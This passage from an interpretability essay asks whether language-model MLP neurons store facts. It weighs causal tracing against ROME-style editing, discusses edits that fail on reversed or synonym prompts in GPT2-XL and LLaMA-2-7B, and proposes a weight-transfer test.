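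Causal tracing can be right even if editing a different layer changes the model's answer. Suppose layer 17 stores the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital and raises the logit of "Dublin" by 3. An editor could change layer 5 so that it raises the logit of "Cork" by 5 whenever the prompt asks for Ireland's capital. The model would then answer "Cork", even though layer 17 is unchanged and layer 5 stored nothing about Ireland before the edit. Editing the layer that stores a fact can also fail if other layers hold a second copy. Editing shows which weights could change the model's answer, and these may differ from the weights that produce its current answer, which tracing tries to find.

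If an edit can succeed at a location that didn't store the fact, a successful edit can't confirm that the fact was stored there. This applies to Dai and colleagues' edits as much as to ROME. A more informative test would be whether the old fact disappears, including when the prompt is worded differently.

The grammar study tested whether ROME's edits carry over in this way. After changing the model's answer for Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, for example, the researchers gave it "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether "Canada" was now more likely than "Italy". They also changed its answers about people's fields of work, such as Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether "linguist" was now more likely than "philosopher".

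| Edit and follow-up | GPT2-XL, edit | GPT2-XL, follow-up | LLaMA-2-7B, edit | LLaMA-2-7B, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital, then the reverse | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |
| The country a city is capital of, then the reverse | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| A field of work, then the occupation | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |

Almost every edit worked on the edited prompt, but most failed when reversed, and nearly half failed with a related word. In another example, the researchers edited GPT2-XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". These failures would make sense if the edit adds a new association without removing the old one, and the model uses the old one whenever the wording doesn't trigger the new one.

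The researchers conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, since someone who knows that Rome is Canada's capital also knows which country has Rome as its capital. This conclusion depends on how strictly "knowledge" is defined. In a key-value memory, looking up "Dublin" from "Ireland" and "Ireland" from "Dublin" requires separate entries, just as a phone book sorted by name is little help in finding the owner of a number. Changing one entry would leave the other unchanged. A failed reversal is therefore evidence against a single record that serves every question about the fact, but it is expected if the fact is stored in one direction. The failures with synonyms are stronger evidence against storage, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" should lead to the same entry.

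### Shared storage is still storage

Those who think neurons store facts can reply that facts are no less stored when they share neurons. For example, three neurons could together store three capitals, with each active neuron raising the logits of two answers by 1.

| Neuron | Active on questions about | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ireland and Italy | "Dublin" and "Rome" |
| b | Ireland and France | "Dublin" and "Paris" |
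| c | France and Italy | "Paris" and "Rome" |

On the Ireland question, neurons a and b are active, so "Dublin" gets 2 while "Paris" and "Rome" get 1 each. The other two questions work the same way. No neuron is used for only one fact, and removing neuron a damages the answers for both Ireland and Italy. But the three facts are entirely in these neurons' weights. Making a and b raise "Cork" instead of "Dublin" edits only the Ireland fact, and the answers for France and Italy still rank first.

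Real models may need to use the same neurons for several facts. The smaller Gemma-2 model has about 240,000 MLP neurons, and Chen and colleagues argue that it probably stores more facts than that. But 240,000 neurons form almost 29 billion pairs, so each fact could still have its own combination. The gradual loss of facts in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the better separation by features are both consistent with facts sharing neurons in this way.

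However, this reply is a considerable concession, because Dai and colleagues proposed that a small set of neurons expresses each fact. An engineer cannot delete a fact spread over thousands of shared neurons by removing four of them. The claim that a fact is distributed is also compatible with almost any ablation result unless it specifies which weights hold the fact. And sharing explains only why neurons fail tests of specificity. The amplifier in the earlier table contains no part of the connection between Ireland and Dublin, regardless of how many other neurons contribute.

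Researchers could test whether the selected neurons store the fact by training two copies of a small model from the same starting point, on texts that differ only in whether they name Ireland's capital. They could then transfer those neurons' weights from the copy that learned the fact to the copy that didn't. If the second copy then outputs "Dublin" for new wordings of the question, but doesn't when the weights of the same number of other neurons are transferred instead, the selected neurons' weights hold at least part of the fact.
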